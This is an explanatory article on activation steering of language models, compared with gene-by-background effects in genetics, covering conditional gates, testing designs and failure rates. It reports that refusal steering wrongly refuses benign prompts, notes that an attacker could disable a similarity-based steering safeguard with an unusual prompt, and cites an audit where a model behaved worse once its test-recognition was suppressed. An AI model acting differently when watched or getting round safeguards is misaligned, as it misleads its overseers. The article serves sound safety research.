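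Neural networks also face a wider range of contexts. Laboratory mice live in similar cages and eat similar food, while a deployed model may receive unfamiliar languages, long documents and the output of other programs. Breeders can rely on average effects partly because each generation inherits nearly the same gene frequencies as the last. Next year's prompts need not resemble this year's, and someone who wants to defeat a steering vector can search for the rare prompts on which it fails. Average effects are therefore less reliable for steering than for breeding.

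Robustness also has different origins in organisms and neural networks. Accidents can disturb an embryo at many stages, and the biologist Conrad Waddington argued that organisms must have evolved resistance to such disturbances, which he called canalization. Populations can also recover from damage. *Beyond Mendel* cites an experiment in which about two-thirds of 180 yeast genotypes with harmful knockouts regained nearly normal fitness through mutations elsewhere in the genome. Training usually rewards a language model only for its performance when intact, so the model should resist interventions less than an organism does. Steering effects should therefore be larger, although backup heads and cancellation provide some resistance. It is harder to say whether weaker resistance also makes the effects more variable, because a buffer like Hsp90 can hide variation until something disturbs the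 buffer.

### Rates, warnings and designs

These differences make it unsafe to apply the genetic percentages to steering. A figure such as 15% to 32% includes only differences large enough to detect in a noisy experiment. Effects in a network can be measured exactly, so almost any vector would show a slightly different effect on two prompts. The share of effects that "depend on context" could then be nearly 100% or nearly zero, depending on the smallest difference the tester decides to count.

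Where reversal rates in yeast and neural networks can be roughly compared, they differ. Reversals between strains made up about 1% of deletion phenotypes in yeast, but about a third of the questions in the multiple-choice steering tests moved the wrong way. The yeast figure would have underestimated the steering figure by a factor of about 30. Moving a vector between models is more like changing the strain. Sinii and colleagues found one reversal in 14 such swaps, too few to estimate a rate.

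Both fields also tend to study interventions that have already succeeded. *Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes* (Brooks, Desai and Carlson, 2026) found in simulations that this can make interactions look simpler than they are. Single effects and low-order interactions usually explained more of the variance for mutations that had accumulated during adaptation than for random mutations. Results from three real datasets were less clear, and only one showed signs that the choice of mutations had produced an unrepresentative sample of interactions. The experiment on blue and red fluorescent proteins tested the intermediates between two working proteins, so the few terms that were enough there may not be enough for random mutations. Researchers have usually searched for a layer and strength that work before they publish a steering vector, which could bias the evidence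 in the same direction.

The warning against testing in a single context does carry over, because it doesn't depend on any particular rate. *Beyond Mendel* observes that the "exact" functions geneticists measure in uniform strains often hold only for the experiment in which they were measured. The same can be true of an honesty vector tested with one model and one style of prompt.

The experimental designs carry over best. Steering researchers can copy the mouse crosses and yeast screens, including separate controls for each background and duplicates to measure false alarms, with far less effort. Tabbaa and colleagues needed more than 1,000 mice to test one gene, while a developer can run 1,000 prompts with and without a steering vector and reuse them for the next vector.

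## Adapting and testing steering across contexts

A developer who knows that a steering vector helps on some inputs and backfires on others doesn't have to apply it to all of them. Many newer methods make the intervention depend on the model's current state:

$$h' = h + \alpha(h)\,v(h).$$

Some adjust only the strength $\alpha$, which can be as simple as switching the vector on or off. Others also change the direction $v$.

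### Steering only when a test passes

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the on/off version of steering, called CAST. It uses an ordinary steering vector, here one for refusal, and a "condition vector" that represents a kind of prompt.

1. Run the model on prompts that meet the condition, such as harmful requests, and on prompts that don't. The main direction in which the two sets of activations differ is the condition vector.
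2. Search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two sets.
3. On a new prompt, measure how closely the state aligns with the condition vector.
4. If the result is on the chosen side of the threshold, add the refusal vector for the rest of the reply.

The search determines which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In one model, harmful prompts had lower alignment than harmless ones, so the refusal vector switched on when alignment fell below 0.048.

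CAST is designed to steer only the prompts where steering is wanted. It doesn't make the vector more reliable on the prompts it steers. Lee and colleagues compared it with an always-on refusal vector, which made models refuse harmless requests as well. In Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, CAST raised the refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts, but only from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause more wrong refusals than correct ones when harmful prompts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a model with these rates would correctly refuse about 91 of them and wrongly refuse about 218 harmless requests.

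### Gates that set the strength at each token

A gate can also vary the steering strength continuously. DSAS, for example, trains a probe to detect the unwanted behavior and steers more strongly when the probe's output is higher. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate gate for each coordinate of the state. The gate leaves a coordinate alone if its values don't reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, or if its current value is more typical of non-toxic text. If a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both, the gate steers it only when its value is above 1.

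Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods at settings that kept general ability within a fixed limit. In Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS plus the coordinate gates. Adding the same gates to CAST lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%.

These gates look only at the current state, so they can't tell a brief lapse from a lasting drift. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, add a memory. Their method, CLABS, steers token $t$ with probability

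$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t ,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $e_t$ is how far the state falls short of the desired level, $\bar e_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other terms are constants. With $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.3$, a shortfall of 1 that has raised the running average only to 0.1 gives a probability of 0.33. If the shortfall lasts until the average is also 1, the probability rises to 0.60.

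Eshraghi and colleagues compared CLABS with other gates that steered the same share of tokens. CLABS and a simpler gate without memory changed behavior the most, and CLABS did best when only a few tokens could be steered. Steering changes the state that the gate reads next, so the system could in principle oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles for suitable constants, but only in a linear approximation of the model's response.

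### Gates for several vectors at once

A vector may also need a different strength when other vectors are active. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep each direction $d$ fixed and learn its strength at every layer as

$$\alpha(h) = w\cdot h + b .$$

If $d$ has length 1 and training produced $w = -d$, the steered state would always have the value $b$ along $d$. Text that already showed the trait would get a smaller push, whereas a fixed coefficient gives all text the same push.

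The study combined nine reply languages with 14 behaviors in nine models. Its score combines success on each target with relevance to the question, and a low value on any one of these measures sharply lowers the score.

| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one active | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
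| Prompting | 72.4 |

Gates trained together also lowered accuracy less than constant strengths did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with these gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

The separately trained gates beat prompting in seven of the nine models when they steered one trait at a time, but did worse than prompting when combined. In combination, each gate received a state that another vector had already changed, and its training had not included such states. Training the gates together solves this problem, but it requires a set of gates for each of the 126 pairs of language and behavior. Separate training requires only 23 sets, one for each language and each behavior.

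### Generating a direction from the prompt

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network, to turn a description of the desired behavior into a steering vector. One version takes only the description as input, so it produces a single vector for each behavior. The best version also takes the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector can differ from prompt to prompt.

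The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B on a scale of 0 to 2. All the user prompts were new, but the hypernetwork had seen some of the descriptions in training.

| Method | Descriptions seen in training | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.32 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector for each behavior | 0.63 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 1.09 | 0.93 |
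| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.09 |

The version that reads the prompt scored considerably higher, but it also has extra attention layers, which may account for part of the gain. Its score fell by 14% on new descriptions, while prompting did as well as before.

### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), trains a small classifier to recognize several traits in the activations. It then changes the state in whatever direction makes the classifier's scores for the wanted traits rise and those for the unwanted traits fall. Abdullah and Mahajani, in *Steering smarter*, explain the update as

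$$a' = a - \alpha\,\nabla_a L(a),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $L$ is the average score of the unwanted traits minus that of the wanted ones. The method repeats this in small steps, because the gradient is accurate only near the current state.

K-Steering's classifier has hidden units with thresholds, so its gradient changes whenever the state crosses one. This lets the method respond to both the prompt and the other traits it is steering. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would amount to adding a fixed vector.

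In Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison, however, K-Steering scored 43.2, lower than steering with constant strengths. This may be because its classifier learns from activations at the last position of a text but steers at every position. The classifier also covers a fixed set of traits, so adding a trait requires retraining it, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out.

First-Order Steering, which is designed for combining behaviors, also uses gradients, but its averaged vector is the same for every input. Kunda and colleagues tested it on three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and together. The requested styles appeared 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best competing method and 27.4% for CAA. The lead over the best competitor was 39.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 3.3 in Mistral 7B and 0.7 in Gemma 4 E2B.

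Three of the competing methods adapt to the current state, and two of those scored below CAA. Adapting to the state therefore doesn't guarantee better results, though Kunda and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, which may not suit these models.

### When a gate meets an unfamiliar context

Every gate, classifier and hypernetwork learns from a particular set of contexts, so it can fail in others. The original evaluation of CAST only weakly tested for such failures, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts.

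In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) wrote harder benign prompts. For each harmful request that a model had answered, they created prompts with the same structure or some of the same words. The table shows how often models answered these prompts and how CAST changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector always on | CAST | Change in MMLU with CAST |
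|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 66.8% | 82.4% | −3.44 points |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 63.2% | 91.4% | −1.16 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 47.8% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8% | 28.4% | 76.8% | −0.52 points |

The gate helped in every model, but Llama still refused about 29% of the benign prompts. The MMLU result does not show these refusals. CAST reacted more to the structure of a request in Llama and more to its words in Gemma.

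A learned generator can also work less well in new cases, as HyperSteer did with new descriptions of behaviors. But some gates do work in new cases. Gurgurov and colleagues' jointly trained gates worked in six languages that were not used in training. Lee and colleagues reversed CAST's test so that a model would refuse everything outside one permitted subject. The model then refused kinds of request that were absent from the training data, such as gambling advice. The reversed test worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

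*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a gate that weakens steering as a prompt becomes less like the examples used to build the intervention, and eventually turns it off. This limits damage from steering in unfamiliar contexts, but if the vector is a safeguard, an attacker could disable it by writing an unusual prompt. A reversed CAST test keeps steering on for unfamiliar prompts, so it will refuse too many harmless ones. The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm.

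### Strain panels and mixed backgrounds

Geneticists can test a mutation in a panel of inbred strains, as in the mouse crosses, or in animals of mixed ancestry. With a panel, they can test many animals from each strain, all with nearly the same genome, and find out which strains respond differently. In a mixed population, each animal has its own combination of variants, so the same number of animals covers more genetic backgrounds, but geneticists can't test the same background twice.

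In *Mixed genetic background better recapitulates developmental and psychiatric phenotypes and heterogeneity*, Dudas, Novak and colleagues (2025) compared the usual laboratory strain, C57BL/6J, with mice of mixed C57BL/6J and 129 ancestry. They tested the effect of four weeks of isolation after weaning, rather than the effect of a mutation. Isolated mice spent more time interacting with an unfamiliar mouse, but the increase was significant only in C57BL/6J. The two groups may not actually respond differently, because the mixed mice also varied more, which makes an effect of the same size harder to detect. Still, the study shows that a result from the standard strain may not reappear in a more varied population.

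A steering developer can have both advantages, by testing many different prompts once and rerunning any of them that give a surprising result.

### Drugs chosen by genotype

Doctors sometimes make use of context dependence. PARP inhibitors, such as olaparib, interfere with an enzyme that helps repair breaks in one strand of DNA. When a cell copies its DNA, some of these unrepaired breaks become breaks in both strands. Cells need the genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* to repair those accurately. People who inherit a faulty copy of one of these genes usually have a working copy in their healthy cells, but their tumor cells have often lost it. The drug can therefore kill tumor cells at doses that healthy cells survive, an application of synthetic lethality.

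For many uses of these drugs, doctors first test for a BRCA mutation. The test plays the same role as the gate in CAST. An average over all patients could make such a drug look nearly useless. If 15% of patients had the mutation, and the drug shrank tumors in 60% of them and 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 13%.

To find out whether a genetic test predicts who will benefit from a drug, researchers need to know how well the drug works in patients with and without the mutation. A steering developer can test a gate in the same way by applying the vector to every test prompt, including those where the gate would turn it off. If the vector works equally well on the prompts where the gate would leave it on and those where it would turn it off, the gate isn't selecting the prompts where steering is reliable, though it may still help avoid unwanted steering.

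A correct test can also go out of date. Some tumors acquire a further mutation that restores BRCA function, and they stop responding to the drug. Fine-tuning can similarly change a model after a developer has calibrated a gate, so both the gate and the vector need retesting.

### A crossed test for a steering vector

A test that changes one thing at a time would miss interactions between prompts, models and other vectors. A crossed test runs every combination of them. For one steering vector, it could work like this:

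1. List the contexts in which the vector will be used. Include ordinary prompts, close variants that should not trigger the behavior, other formats and languages, each model version, and any other vectors that will be active.
2. Choose the layer, coefficient and any gate settings on a development set. Then freeze them, as Raj did before the final test of each vector.
3. Run every new prompt on every model, with and without the vector, and with and without the other vectors.
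4. Repeat the steered runs with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and token positions.
5. Report the whole distribution of effects for each combination of model and co-active vectors, including the median, the worst 5% and the share reversed.

Testing a vector on 300 prompts and three models, with one other vector either on or off, takes 300 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 21,600 runs. Each setting needs 12 runs because the model runs once without the tested vector, once with it, and once with each of ten random vectors. If the outcome is the logit difference between two answers, each run produces a single token. Free text takes longer because each setting needs several replies.

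The random vectors show how much adding any vector of that size would change an answer. Some will move an answer in the wrong direction by chance, usually only a little. A tester can therefore set a margin, such as the effect size that 95% of the random vectors stay below, and keep a separate count of reversals that exceed it.

Results for each setting should be kept separate. If a vector has the wrong effect on 2% of prompts when used alone and on 20% when a second vector is active, the overall figure of 11% describes neither setting. Running the same prompts in every setting also lets researchers apply the epistasis formula to each prompt and find those where the second vector reverses the first vector's effect.

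### How many contexts are enough

Suppose a vector reverses on a share $p$ of contexts. The chance of seeing no reversals in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a reversal | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
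| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One reversal in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since it would mean 10,000 reversals in a million uses.

The trials must be independent. If 300 prompts consist of 30 questions with ten paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. Running the same 300 prompts on three models doesn't make 900 independent trials either.

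The limit also applies only to the kinds of context in the sample. If a vector's effect always reverses on prompts with a certain feature, and one prompt in 1,000 has that feature, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including none that do. A developer who suspects such a feature can check by testing 300 prompts that have it.

The limits are much higher for models. If steering reverses in none of three tested models, the upper limit on the share of other models of the same kind in which it reverses is 63%. Even with 33 models, the limit would be 8.7%. Few developers could test enough models to support a general claim, so testing each model they intend to use makes more sense.

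### Uses that tolerate failure

Steering can fail on many prompts and still be useful in an audit, because the auditor needs to find a problem only once. If steering brings out a hidden behavior with 10% probability on each prompt, independently of the others, an auditor who tries 30 prompts has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. The vectors that made Hahm and colleagues' models show a second habit could help an auditor discover what a model learned in training.

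Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes a pre-release audit that used steering. The researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognizing a test, to see whether they partly explained the model's good behavior. In some cases, the model behaved worse with them suppressed.

Such results need the same random controls as any other steering experiment, because strong steering can produce bad behavior that the model would never show without it. Finding no bad behavior is also weak evidence of safety if the steering vector may not have worked.

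Companies have published steering tools more often than detailed accounts of using them in products. Lee and colleagues, most of them at IBM, released CAST as open-source software. Abdullah and Mahajani, writing for the consultancy Thoughtworks, think early experiments with steering a single trait are viable in production, but call K-Steering a research topic still. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat steering as a practical means of control but list failure under deployment among the risks of such methods.

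In a product, occasional steering failures are easiest to accept when the consequences are small and someone can notice and correct them, as with tone or brevity. They are also acceptable when steering is used to generate synthetic training data, if a separate check removes the bad examples. They are much less acceptable when steering is the only safeguard against a harmful answer.

A second safeguard helps most if it fails in different contexts from steering. Suppose steering fails on 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests will get through both. If the filter misses every harmful answer that steering fails to prevent, 5% will get through, the same as with no filter.
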